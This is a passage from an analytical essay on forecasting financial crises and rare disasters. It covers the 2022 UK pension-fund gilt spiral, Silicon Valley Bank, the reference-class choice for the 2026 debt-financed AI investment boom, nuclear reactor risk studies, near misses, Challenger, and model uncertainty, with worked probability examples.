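More recent data provide little evidence either way, because rich countries have had hardly any systemic crises since the euro crisis. A model that has given no warnings since then may be accurate, or may be unable to detect the next kind of crisis. Fouliard and colleagues admit that their method can't predict a type of crisis that has never happened, such as one caused by a cyber-attack. Stulz likewise concludes that better data have made some kinds of crisis predictable but not others.

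### British pension funds in September 2022

Models based on credit booms leave out episodes like those in Britain in September 2022 and the United States in March 2023. Private debt had not been growing fast relative to GDP before either one.

On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Yields on long-term gilts (British government bonds) rose by more than a percentage point within days, meaning their prices fell sharply. The fall was especially dangerous for pension schemes that used *liability-driven investment*. They had borrowed to buy extra gilts, because the value of long-term gilts rises and falls with the cost of the pensions the schemes owe.

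A fund with £100 of capital might borrow £200 and buy £300 of gilts, each of which makes a single payment in 20 years. If the yield rises from 3.7% to 5%, the gilts are worth only £234 and the fund's capital falls to £34. Its holdings are now almost seven times its capital, instead of three. To get back to three, it has to raise cash from the pension schemes or sell about £132 of gilts, more than half of what it has left. When many funds do this at once, prices fall further and they all have to sell more.

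The schemes needed cash faster than they could raise it, though most weren't becoming poorer overall, since higher yields also reduced the present cost of their pensions. On 28 September the Bank of England started buying gilts to stop the spiral, and it eventually bought about £19 billion. No bank failed, so an early-warning model that gave no signal would not have missed a financial crisis. But the Bank thought the danger to the financial system was serious enough to intervene.

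Several groups could see the weakness. Fund managers knew how much they had borrowed and could calculate the rise in yields that would leave them short of cash. In 2018 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee published an assessment of borrowing by non-bank investors and the sudden demands for cash they might face. In 2019 the Pensions Regulator surveyed how much large pension schemes had borrowed.

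The size of the shock was much harder to foresee from past data. According to the Bank, 30-year yields rose more than twice as much over four days as in any other four-day period since 2000. Managers who prepared for the worst move in that record would have had too little cash. In March 2023 the Financial Policy Committee recommended that these funds be able to survive a rise of at least about 2.5 percentage points. Regulators could have asked for this earlier without predicting the tax cuts, as long as they allowed for a rise larger than any in the past data.

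### American banks in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank grew mainly by taking deposits rather than making loans. Its deposits roughly tripled, from \$62 billion at the end of 2019 to \$189 billion at the end of 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. The Federal Reserve then raised its interest rate from near zero to more than 4.5% in less than a year, and the bonds lost value.

Anyone who read the bank's accounts could find the loss. At the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about \$15 billion less than their balance-sheet value, and its shareholders' equity was about \$16 billion. Accounting rules let the bank leave this loss out of its reported capital as long as it didn't sell the bonds, so its capital still looked comfortable. The loss became urgent when depositors wanted their money. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold other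 bonds at a loss and needed new capital, and the run came the next day.

The bank's supervisors knew about many of its problems. A Federal Reserve review published that April counted 31 open supervisory findings against the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks, and criticised supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. The Fed's stress tests would not have helped much. The bank had grown so fast that it wasn't yet subject to them, and the severe scenario for 2022 was a deep recession with falling interest rates, which would have raised the value of its bonds.

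The danger also had a close American precedent. Many savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made mortgage loans, had lent at low fixed rates for decades. When interest rates soared in the early 1980s, they had to pay depositors much more, and many became insolvent. A forecaster who looked only for credit booms would have missed this precedent, but one who asked who would lose money if interest rates rose could easily have found it.

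It was still hard to tell which banks would fail. Shortly after the run, Erica Jiang, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru estimated that about 10% of American banks had larger unrecognised losses, relative to their size, than Silicon Valley Bank. Almost all of these more than 400 banks survived, so an alarm based only on such losses would nearly always have been false. Silicon Valley Bank stood out much more for its reliance on uninsured deposits, which only about 1% of banks exceeded. The combination of large losses and depositors with a reason to run was far more worrying than either alone.

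### Forecasting market stress instead of crises

Some researchers now try to forecast trouble in particular markets, which occurs more often than a national banking crisis and so provides more data. In *Predicting financial market stress with machine learning* (2025), Iñaki Aldasoro and three co-authors built measures of stress in the American markets for government bonds, foreign exchange and short-term loans. They used machine learning to forecast the whole range of likely stress up to a year ahead, including the worst outcomes. Their forecast errors were up to 27% smaller than those of a standard model that used only past values of the stress measure. Scarce funding and investors who had taken on too much risk were among the most useful warning signs.

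This approach is closer to what a regulator would have needed in September 2022 than a count of credit booms. But the 27% is the best result, not the typical one, and a smaller error doesn't by itself mean that the model would have given a useful alarm. Along with a forecast of stress in the bond market, a regulator would have needed to know who had borrowed to buy the bonds. Otherwise, the regulator could have known that yields might jump but not that pension funds would have to sell.

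## How the choice of comparison changes the forecast

Two forecasters who agree on all the facts of a new case can still give very different probabilities if they compare it with different past cases. For example, central banks have compared the increasingly debt-financed AI boom of 2026 with both the dot-com boom, which ended without a banking crisis, and the subprime boom, which ended in the crisis of 2008.

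### Jack, Jill and a new board game

De Scheemaekere, Oosterlinck and Szafarz (2014), in *Issues in Identifying Economic Crises*, blame economists' poor forecasting record partly on this reference-class problem. They illustrate it with an example of two friends. Jack has won two of his ten games of chess against Jill and six of their ten games of tennis. They are now playing a board game that is new to both. Jack's chance of winning is 40% if the right comparison is all their past games, and 20% if it is only their board games. If the right comparison is only this new game, there is no record to use.

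Reading the new game's rules would help much more in choosing the right comparison than counting wins more carefully. Chess is a good guide if the game rewards planning several moves ahead, but if the players mostly roll dice, Jack's chance is close to 50% whatever happened at chess or tennis. Counting won't settle the choice, and two wins in ten games are compatible with a true chance anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

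De Scheemaekere and colleagues are too demanding when they conclude that estimating the probability of a crisis is pointless until economists have sorted every imaginable kind of crisis into unambiguous classes. Doctors estimate the risk of diseases whose boundaries they still argue about, and the red-zone indicator distinguished dangerous years from quiet ones even though economists disagree about which episodes were crises. De Scheemaekere and colleagues also make narrower complaints, which are harder to dismiss.

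Economists keep adjusting their idea of a crisis to fit the latest one. Barrell and Davis's team, for example, added property prices and bank capital to their warning model after mortgage losses had ruined banks. A fixed numerical threshold doesn't solve the problem. Reinhart and Rogoff count inflation above 20% a year as a crisis, but De Scheemaekere and colleagues ask why the line isn't at 19% or 21%. Some Latin American countries have lived for years with inflation that Europeans would consider a disaster.

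### Crises that somebody stopped

De Scheemaekere and colleagues also complain that lists of crises leave out averted ones. They compare this to studying a disease without asking why some people never catch it.

Leaving out averted crises can also bias the base rate. Suppose that 40 of 100 credit booms led to crises, and that the authorities prevented crises in another 15. A forecaster who counts only the crises that happened gets a base rate of 40%, while one who includes the averted ones gets 55%. The lower figure is right if the authorities will be equally able to help next time; otherwise, the higher one is.

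The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in September 1998, after borrowing more than \$100 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought its main creditors together, 14 of them put in about \$3.6 billion, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates three times that autumn. Lists of crises therefore treat 1998 as an uneventful year for American banks. A central bank can cut rates much more easily when inflation is low, and in November 2026 inflation was not low. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes the major central banks as raising rates because higher energy prices had pushed up inflation. That is a reason to put less trust in a base rate that counts years with successful rescues as years without a crisis.

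De Scheemaekere and colleagues think economists imagine too few kinds of crisis. A crisis caused by a new technology can't appear in records from before the technology existed, so its past frequency is zero no matter how dangerous it is.

### When everything is unprecedented

The economist Stephen Roach makes the opposite complaint in FA Magazine. He writes that for more than 50 years he has heard people call current changes unprecedented and claim that forecasting has never been harder. He lists 16 upheavals between 1982 and 2023 and concludes that crises are now the rule.

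Roach gets this result from a very wide reference class. His list includes Enron's accounting fraud, the trade war between the United States and China, and the pandemic. Only about seven of the 16 were financial crises in the sense used here: those in Latin America, Japan, Mexico, Asia and the euro area, the American savings and loan crisis, and the subprime crisis. That is one every six years somewhere in the world, and we can't infer much from that rate about the chance of a crisis in a particular country.

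Roach agrees with De Scheemaekere and colleagues that people prepare for the last crisis. After 1997, Asian governments built up large reserves of foreign currency. These would have helped against another run on their currencies, but the next crash was in technology shares.

Whether the AI boom is unprecedented depends on which part we look at. Nobody has built data centres on this scale, but people have often borrowed to build something new before they knew who would pay for it.

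### What the central banks counted

According to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, most *hyperscalers*, the companies that run the largest data centres, invested more in 2026 than their operations brought in, and have borrowed much of the difference. On 13 November the Federal Reserve reported that companies had issued more than \$680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October. UA.News' *Fed finds over $3T in off-balance-sheet AI obligations* puts the figure for all of 2023 at \$130 billion. Over the same period, this borrowing grew from less than 6% to about 31% of the investment-grade debt issued by non-financial companies. Habertürk's *Fed'in raporu yapay zekanın finansal istikrara yönelik riskler arasında öne çıktığını gösterdi* (2026) adds that more than \$1.1 trillion of such debt was outstanding in public markets, besides private loans that are hard to measure.

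In a speech about the AI boom on 16 November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said he expected the seven largest AI companies to owe more than \$800 billion by the end of the year (Richter, 2026, *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*). The seven are Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. They have also made promises that don't yet count as debt, which Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) puts at more than \$2 trillion of guarantees and contracts, plus nearly \$1 trillion of leases that haven't started.

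Two days after Barr's speech, the European Central Bank (ECB) published its own estimate of more than \$4 trillion. The ECB used a different method and added Anthropic, an AI company, to the seven (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* puts the ECB's estimate at \$4.5 trillion, almost four times the figure for 2025.

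Reading these totals as \$3 or \$4 trillion of hidden debt would overstate what the companies owe. As Barr pointed out, companies report most of these commitments without discounting future payments. A company that promises \$1 billion a year for 15 years has committed \$15 billion, but at an interest rate of 6% the promise is worth \$9.7 billion today. Some of the money will buy electricity that the companies need anyway, and they may never have to pay out on a guarantee.

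### If it is like the telecom boom

The Federal Reserve compared the hyperscalers' investment and borrowing since 2020 with the broadband buildout that began in 1995. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* reports that the AI companies hadn't yet overtaken the telecom companies but might soon.

In both booms, companies built capacity before they had enough paying customers, and suppliers helped finance the buyers. In the 1990s the telecom equipment maker Lucent lent money to its customers. Chipmakers and hyperscalers now hold more than \$100 billion of shares in AI developers and cloud start-ups, which spend much of the money on chips or computing from their investors. Central bankers call this *circular financing*. If a chipmaker invests \$10 billion in a start-up that spends \$8 billion of it on the chipmaker's chips, the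 chipmaker reports \$8 billion of sales although no outside customer has paid anything. If the start-up never finds enough customers, the chipmaker loses its investment and future sales to the start-up.

The companies at the centre of the boom are much stronger than most telecom start-ups were. *US Fed Gov. Jefferson says AI stock swings pose less threat* (Roland, 2025) quotes the Federal Reserve's Philip Jefferson as saying that AI-related share trading was concentrated among "established firms with actual earnings". That was a good point in November 2025, but it is less reassuring now because most hyperscalers spend more than they bring in.

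In another respect, AI lenders are worse off than telecom lenders. Much of the fibre-optic cable that lay unused after 2000 was valuable years later, but old chips may never be valuable again. Suppose a lender lends \$80 against \$100 of chips, and the borrower repays it in equal parts over six years. If the chips lose 30% of their value each year, they are worth \$49 after two years, when the borrower still owes \$53.

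The telecom comparison implies heavy losses for shareholders and some bondholders, and perhaps a recession, but no banking crisis. As a rough estimate, if a third of the \$1.1 trillion of publicly traded debt defaults and lenders recover 40% of it, they lose \$220 billion, or about 0.7% of American GDP. The fall in share prices could do more damage. If shareholders lose \$15 trillion and spend 3 cents less for every dollar lost, annual spending falls by \$450 billion, or about 1.4% of GDP. WOKV's *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* reports that Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, described such a scenario on 16 November, in which investors expect lower returns, share prices fall, and unemployment rises.

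### If it is like subprime

The ECB wrote that the rapid move to debt finance "invokes historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles", although it didn't call AI a bubble. Lichtenberg compares the features that worried the ECB with what happened in 2007 and 2008. Banks then held mortgage securities in separate vehicles off their balance sheets, and in December 2007 Citigroup had to take back \$49 billion of these assets. Today a developer may build a data centre, lease it to a hyperscaler and borrow against the promised rent. Under American accounting rules, the hyperscaler doesn't record the lease as a liability until it can use the building.

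Investors may also doubt the credit ratings. Meta's \$27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana belongs mostly to funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl. The bonds that financed it were rated A+ but yielded 6.58%, which is high for debt considered that safe. According to Realtid, the ECB found that hyperscalers' bonds had performed worse than those of other companies with the same rating.

The closest resemblance to subprime may be in the guarantees on debt used to buy AI chips. *Bond traders agonise over $70 bn of shadow credit backstops* (Seligson and Barbuscia) describes how they work. A company set up for the purpose borrows money to buy chips and leases them to an AI company. If the AI company stops paying, the lenders lease the chips to someone else or sell them. If this doesn't raise enough to repay the debt, a guarantor such as the chipmaker pays the rest.

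Suppose the lenders are still owed \$6 billion when one AI company fails. If the rest of the industry is healthy, the chips might sell for \$5 billion, leaving the guarantor to pay \$1 billion. In a general slump, they might sell for only \$2 billion. The guarantor would then owe \$4 billion on this deal, and would probably owe money on many similar deals too, just when it is selling fewer chips. An analyst who studied only isolated failures would underestimate these losses, as would one who studied mortgage defaults only while house prices were rising and then had to forecast losses when prices fell.

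The resemblance is much weaker for the risk of runs. The vehicles of 2007 depended on short-term debt. *Private credit*, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, pays for a growing part of the AI boom. According to an ECB study reported in Ara's *The ECB warns of the AI bubble*, these funds have mostly long-term funding and don't borrow much. Relative to GDP, the whole American private-credit market is about half the size of the subprime market in 2006. Euro-area banks' direct exposure is also small. UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area* puts their commitments to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain at €24.3 billion.

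American banks are more exposed. Mint reports that the largest ones had close to \$1 trillion at stake in technology companies, data-centre developers, related financing vehicles and electricity companies. This is the amount they could lose if no borrower repaid anything, so it isn't a forecast of losses.

If the subprime comparison is right, the same \$220 billion of losses could do far more harm. If lenders whose assets are ten times their capital take half the loss, they have to raise \$110 billion of new capital or cut their assets by \$1.1 trillion. If pension funds that haven't borrowed take the whole loss, savers are poorer but nobody has to stop lending.

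The choice between telecom and subprime therefore depends largely on who holds the debt and whether they borrowed to buy it. UA.News reports that the riskier parts of the debt may end up with high-yield bond funds, insurers and private-credit vehicles, but Barr warned that it is hard to know where the risk is. Because the amount of debt was still limited, he was less worried about direct losses than about hedge funds that had borrowed to buy shares and might all have to sell at once. TechCentral.ie's *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash* reports that the ECB could already point to one American hedge fund that had collapsed after making AI investments with borrowed money.

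### Railways and radios

The ECB has also compared AI with the railways of the nineteenth century and the radio and electricity boom of the 1920s, TechCentral.ie reports. This wider class of technology booms suggests a much higher risk of a banking panic than telecom alone. Panics followed the British railway boom of the 1840s, the American railway boom of the early 1870s and the boom of the 1920s, but not the dot-com boom. Three panics in four booms would imply a 75% probability of a panic.

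That figure is almost worthless. It rests on only four booms, which people remember because they ended in crashes. The list omits technologies such as the refrigerator, which spread without a crash. To get a usable base rate, a forecaster would have to list technologies by how much investment they attracted, without looking at what happened afterwards. Barr acknowledged that the AI boom might also end harmlessly, with customers using all the capacity that companies are now building.

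### Whether the United States is in the red zone

Greenwood and colleagues place a case in the red zone for businesses if, over three years, business debt grew by more than about 9 percentage points of GDP and share prices rose by more than about 30% after inflation.

American share prices easily met their part of the test. The S&P 500 index rose by nearly 80% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or about 60% after inflation. *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 share prices were close to a record relative to companies' long-run earnings.

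Orrick's *Fed releases its semiannual Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that total business and household debt was still falling relative to GDP, using data up to 23 April. Business debt could have risen by 9 points while the total fell only if household debt had fallen by even more, which is very unlikely. The household red zone also requires a large rise in debt, so the United States was almost certainly in neither the business nor the household red zone.

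The borrowing since April doesn't change this. American GDP is roughly \$32 trillion, so 9 percentage points of GDP is about \$2.9 trillion. Publicly traded AI debt totals only \$1.1 trillion, and some of it is more than three years old.

Counting the \$3 trillion of other commitments as debt could put the country past the threshold, but the comparison would be unfair because Greenwood's team didn't add such commitments to the debts of earlier booms. It would also count part of the \$3 trillion twice, since a developer's loan is already in the debt figures and the developer repays it with the hyperscaler's lease payments. The commitments therefore don't put the country in the red zone, though they are a good reason to worry that the official debt figures understate the danger.

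### Mixing the comparisons

A forecaster who isn't sure which comparison is right can use more than one. Suppose she gives a weight of $w$ to the possibility that the AI boom is as dangerous as a red zone, where about 40% of cases led to a financial crisis within three years, and the remaining weight to normal times, where about 7% did. Her forecast is

$$P = 0.40w + 0.07(1-w).$$

| Weight on the red zone | Chance of a financial crisis within three years |
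|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 40% |

These weights are illustrative and not estimated from data. Official figures show debt falling relative to GDP, so a forecaster who relied on them alone would choose a weight near zero. To justify a weight of 0.3, she would have to think there is a substantial chance that the off-balance-sheet commitments work like ordinary debt, or that lenders have borrowed more than anyone can see.

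The rates are also uncertain. If the true red-zone rate is between 25% and 66%, giving it a weight of 0.3 produces a forecast between 12% and 25%. The 7% rate for the other comparison may be too low, because Greenwood's team found a rate of 11% when share prices had soared but credit growth was moderate. Using 11% raises the forecast from 17% to 20%.

An explicit weight makes it easier to see how far new evidence should move the forecast. Suppose investigators find that private-credit funds have borrowed heavily from banks, and the forecaster thinks this discovery is three times as likely if the boom is as dangerous as a red zone. Her odds triple from 3:7 to 9:7, which raises the weight from 0.3 to 0.56 and brings the forecast to 26%.

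Other evidence is harder to interpret. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports that after a recent fall in prices, some lenders became reluctant to finance more AI projects and companies shelved some bond sales. This could mean lenders are still cautious, which is unlike a red zone, or that Kindleberger's period of distress is beginning.

All these forecasts are for a financial crisis. A forecaster predicting whether AI shares will crash would use a different class, such as the industry run-ups described earlier, about half of which ended in a crash. She could give a 50% chance of a crash in AI shares and a 17% chance of a financial crisis without contradicting herself.

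### What 87% measures

*AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that 87% of the people surveyed in the Federal Reserve's November report named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. This figure measures concern and is not a forecast. A Federal Reserve table shows that 9% named AI in spring 2025 and 30% that autumn.

The survey is small. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York spoke to 20 people in spring 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, and to 23 in the autumn. The increase from 50% to 87% means about 20 people named AI, up from about ten. The respondents work at banks, investment funds and similar firms and follow much of the same news, so their answers aren't fully independent.

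Even a survey of thousands would have the same problem, because it counts how many people mention a risk, not how likely they think it is. Of two people who mention an AI-related crisis, one who puts the chance at 3% counts as much as one who puts it at 30%. If everybody mentions only risks they put above 5%, and everybody's estimate for AI rises from 4% to 6%, the survey result jumps from 0 to 100% and stays there even if their estimates then rise to 60%.

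The answers also combine several different dangers. Some respondents worried about complicated financing or disappointing profits, and others about AI-assisted cyberattacks, which could happen without any borrowing to build data centres. In autumn 2025 the most common answer was policy uncertainty, which 61% of respondents named, twice the share that named AI.

The rise to 87% is good evidence that financial professionals are paying more attention to AI. To learn how likely they think a crisis is, the New York Fed would have to ask each of them for the probability of a specific event by a specific date.

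## Estimating a failure that has not happened, and preparing without an estimate

A forecaster may be asked for the probability of a specific kind of crisis that has never occurred. Engineers often have the same problem. They can calculate the probability of a failure from the records of the parts that would have to break, or study occasions when the system nearly failed. Nuclear reactors are a good test of both methods, because engineers published a probability of disaster in 1975 and several disasters followed.

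### Breaking a reactor into parts

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the chance of a major accident at an American power plant. There had been no such accidents to count, but pumps, valves and switches fail fairly often, so Rasmussen proposed to calculate the probability of each chain of failures that could cause a major accident and add up the probabilities. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission's technical adviser Stephen Hanauer was persuaded but wondered whether they dared attempt it yet.

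The study, known as WASH-1400, came out in October 1975 and combined two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with a mishap, such as a leaking pipe, and branches each time a safety system works or fails. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of one of those systems and works back to the broken parts that could have caused it.

Suppose that a cooling pipe leaks once in 1,000 years. The backup cooling fails if both of its pumps fail, or if the power supply they share fails. Each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, and the power supply has a 1 in 5,000 chance. The probability of a leak without backup cooling is then

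$$0.001 \times (0.01^2 + 0.0002) = 3 \times 10^{-7}$$

a year, or about one in 3.3 million. The power supply contributes twice as much to the danger as the pumps, although it is far more reliable than either of them.

WASH-1400 estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Combining the chances of individual failures gave an estimate about 50 times as high as experts' earlier guess of one in a million.

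An analyst could draw similar trees for a bank, but they would work less well because a withdrawal, unlike a pump failure, can happen because a depositor expects others to withdraw. The method is better suited to the mechanical parts of finance, such as a payment system, or a pension fund that has to sell bonds when yields pass a certain level.

### When the backups fail together

In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the regulation of reactors, asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound but were certain that the study had understated its margins of error. They couldn't tell whether its estimate was too high or too low. The study gave operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency,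 which pushed the estimate up, but it also dealt inadequately with *common-cause failures*, in which one event disables several parts at once.

Lewis and his co-authors imagine an accident that requires three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The chance of all three is one in a million. If 5% of each system's failures instead come from something that disables all three systems, such as a fire, the chance of all three failing is at least $0.01 \times 0.05$, or 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times as high. A national housing slump similarly raised the risk to the safest slice of a mortgage pool, because it caused many mortgages to default together.

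The WASH-1400 team allowed for common causes only in chains of failure they had already identified as dangerous. A common cause could also make a different chain dangerous, and no team can list every chain. Lewis and colleagues thought the best defence was to guard against the causes themselves, most of which people already knew. Their list included fires, earthquakes, floods and tsunamis.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had already shown the danger. Human error started it, and it disabled safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because the plant broke the rules on keeping their cables apart. Yet WASH-1400, which came out seven months later, doesn't treat fire as an important cause of accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group, complains more broadly that reactor risk studies assume plants always meet the safety requirements,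 although more than a thousand violations come to light every year.

### The accidents that followed

The NRC accepted Lewis's review and told its staff to use the method with caution. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the NRC, one senior official recalled that this "had a chilling effect on the staff". On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

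American power reactors had by then operated for a little over 400 reactor-years. If the WASH-1400 figure was right, the chance of a meltdown in that time was only about 2%. The accident is therefore evidence against the figure, though a single accident isn't enough to determine how wrong it was.

WASH-1400 was much better at describing how a meltdown might happen than at estimating its probability. At Three Mile Island, an ordinary interruption in the water supply led to a small loss of coolant through a valve stuck open, and operators misled by their instruments then cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had identified such interruptions, small losses of coolant and human error as important sources of danger. Six months before the accident, Lewis and his co-authors had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect these findings. Someone who ignored the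 report's probability estimate and read only its list of dangerous sequences would have been well prepared.

The next severe meltdown was at Chernobyl in 1986. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators, and three reactors melted. The world's power reactors had by then run for about 14,500 reactor-years. A rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years would predict 0.7 meltdowns in that time, but there had been five. If meltdowns were independent, the chance of five or more at that rate would be about 1 in 1,000. If Fukushima counts as one event, the total is three, and the chance of three or more is about 4%.

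This comparison is somewhat unfair because WASH-1400 covered American designs, not Soviet ones. The United States has had one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and the WASH-1400 rate gives a 22% chance of at least one over that period. The rate may therefore have been about right for American reactors, or several times too low. But nobody should have applied it to a plant where one wave could flood most of the generators.

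### Counting near misses

The second method uses partial failures, which engineers can learn from long before a disaster. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a 1 in 100 chance, then for every accident there should be about 10,000 occasions on which the first failure happens and about 100 on which the first two do.

To turn near misses into a probability, an analyst estimates how likely each one was to become a full failure. If the $i$-th near miss had a chance $c_i$ of doing so, and the record covers $T$ years, the estimated rate of full failures is

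$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_i c_i.$$

Suppose a country has had no financial crisis in 40 years but has rescued its banks three times, and each rescue had a 20% chance of failing. The estimated crisis rate is $(3 \times 0.2)/40$, or 1.5% a year. If each rescue had a 50% chance of failing, the estimate rises to 3.75% a year.

The method's weakness is that someone has to supply $c_i$. WASH-1400 put the chance that the Browns Ferry fire would melt the core at 1 in 300. Over 400 reactor-years, that would add one meltdown per 120,000 reactor-years to the estimate. If the chance was 1 in 10, the fire alone would add one per 4,000 reactor-years.

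Lewis and his co-authors declined to say whether 1 in 300 was right, because they doubted that anyone could calculate it. The fire became most dangerous after five and a half hours, when the last four pressure-relief valves failed because frequent use had emptied the tank of compressed air that operated them. The WASH-1400 team treated the time of this failure as random and calculated a 63% chance that it would have come earlier. Their formula took no account of how much air was left. Applied to a car that travels 250 miles on one tank of petrol, it gives about a one in seven chance of travelling 500 on the next.

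An event is a near miss only if chance played a part in the outcome. Lewis and his co-authors give the example of a meteorite that lands within a hundred yards of you, which is a near miss because it could as easily have landed on you. They don't count the hundreds of cars that pass within five feet of yours every day, because the drivers are steering.

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows how informative partial failures can be. The shuttle broke up in January 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed on a cold morning. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who opposed the launch had no large statistical trials. But they had inspection results for the boosters NASA had recovered from 23 earlier flights, and seven of those flights had damaged seals.

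The night before the Challenger launch, the discussion focused on the flights with seal damage, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather. Including the undamaged flights shows that damage was more common in the cold. All four flights launched below 65°F (18°C) had damage, compared with only three of the 19 warmer ones. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used these data to estimate that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic seal failure. They made this estimate after the disaster, and it extrapolates well below any temperature in the record. Still, the risk would have been unacceptable even if their estimate was five times too high.

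### Allowing for a wrong model

Every probability from a model is really the probability if the model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the correction:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid \text{right})\,P(\text{right}) + P(X \mid \text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong}).$$

Suppose that a bank's model gives a bond a 0.1% chance of default. There is a 5% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the chance of default is 30%. Then

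$$P(X) = 0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.05 \approx 1.6\%.$$

The bond is 16 times as risky as the model implies. Almost all of the risk comes from the second term, so improving the model's own estimate would achieve little. Even if that estimate fell from 0.1% to zero, the total would still be 1.5%.

These numbers are close to S&P's estimate and the actual default rate for AAA-rated CDOs in the 2008 crisis. An investor in 2006 could hardly have known to use 30% as the figure for a wrong model, but many other values also produce a large correction.

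| Chance that the model is wrong | Total risk if a wrong model means 10% | Total risk if a wrong model means 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 3.1% |

Ord and colleagues collect evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. Hospital staff give the wrong dose for about 1 to 2% of the drugs they administer. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. Before an American particle collider started up, physicists calculated that it had a less than 2 in a billion chance per year of producing matter that would destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

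An estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in the arithmetic, the model or the theory behind the model. The designers of an American nuclear test in 1954 predicted a force of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15, because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. In finance, an error of theory would be a flaw in the efficient-market hypothesis, which many pricing models assume. Checking a model's arithmetic would not reveal such a flaw.

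If a model that puts the risk at 0.1% is wrong, the true risk can't be much lower, but it could be much higher. A model that puts the risk at 40% could be far off in either direction. A second, independent argument can reduce the doubt about a low estimate. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. But two banks that fit similar models to the same ten good years don't have independent arguments.

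### Whether good forecasters can judge extreme risks

If models can't supply a trustworthy probability, perhaps people with a good forecasting record can. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a team in forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies, and called the volunteers who did best "superforecasters". In 2022 Taleb and two co-authors wrote that the project is a "masquerade" when applied to extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) defended it in *False Dichotomy Alert*.

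The tournaments scored forecasters on more than 400 questions over four years, using the *Brier score*. This is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, so lower is better. A 70% forecast of something that happens scores $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Tetlock's team had average scores 25 to 70% lower than its competitors, which included a market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

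This is strong evidence that some people are better than others at forecasting ordinary political events. But the organisers chose questions about outcomes to which experts gave a probability between 10% and 90%. If the true probability is $p$ and a forecaster says $q$, this adds $(q-p)^2$ to the expected score. A forecast of 40% when the true probability is 60% adds 0.04. A forecast of 1% when the true probability is 0.1% is ten times too high, but it adds only 0.00008, which is too little for a tournament of 400 questions to detect.

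Tetlock and colleagues concede much of this. They expect training to help less as events get rarer, and say nobody knows where it stops helping. They also use a hypothetical comparison, based loosely on tournament results, to show how much extra skill helps someone who wants to predict a given share of events.

| Share of events caught | False-alarm rate, superforecasters | False-alarm rate, ordinary forecasters |
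|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The better forecasters give half as many false alarms if the user can tolerate missing half the events, but they are only slightly better if the user must catch nearly all of them.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered that even a perfect probability would not be enough. A forecaster may know the chance $P_K$ that losses exceed some threshold $K$, but a decision-maker also needs to know how large those losses will be. The expected loss from outcomes beyond the threshold is

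$$G_K = K P_K + \int_K^\infty P_x \, dx.$$

The first term treats every loss beyond the threshold as if it were exactly $K$, and the second adds the excess. Under a power law with an exponent $\alpha$ above 1, the formula simplifies to

$$G_K = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\, K P_K.$$

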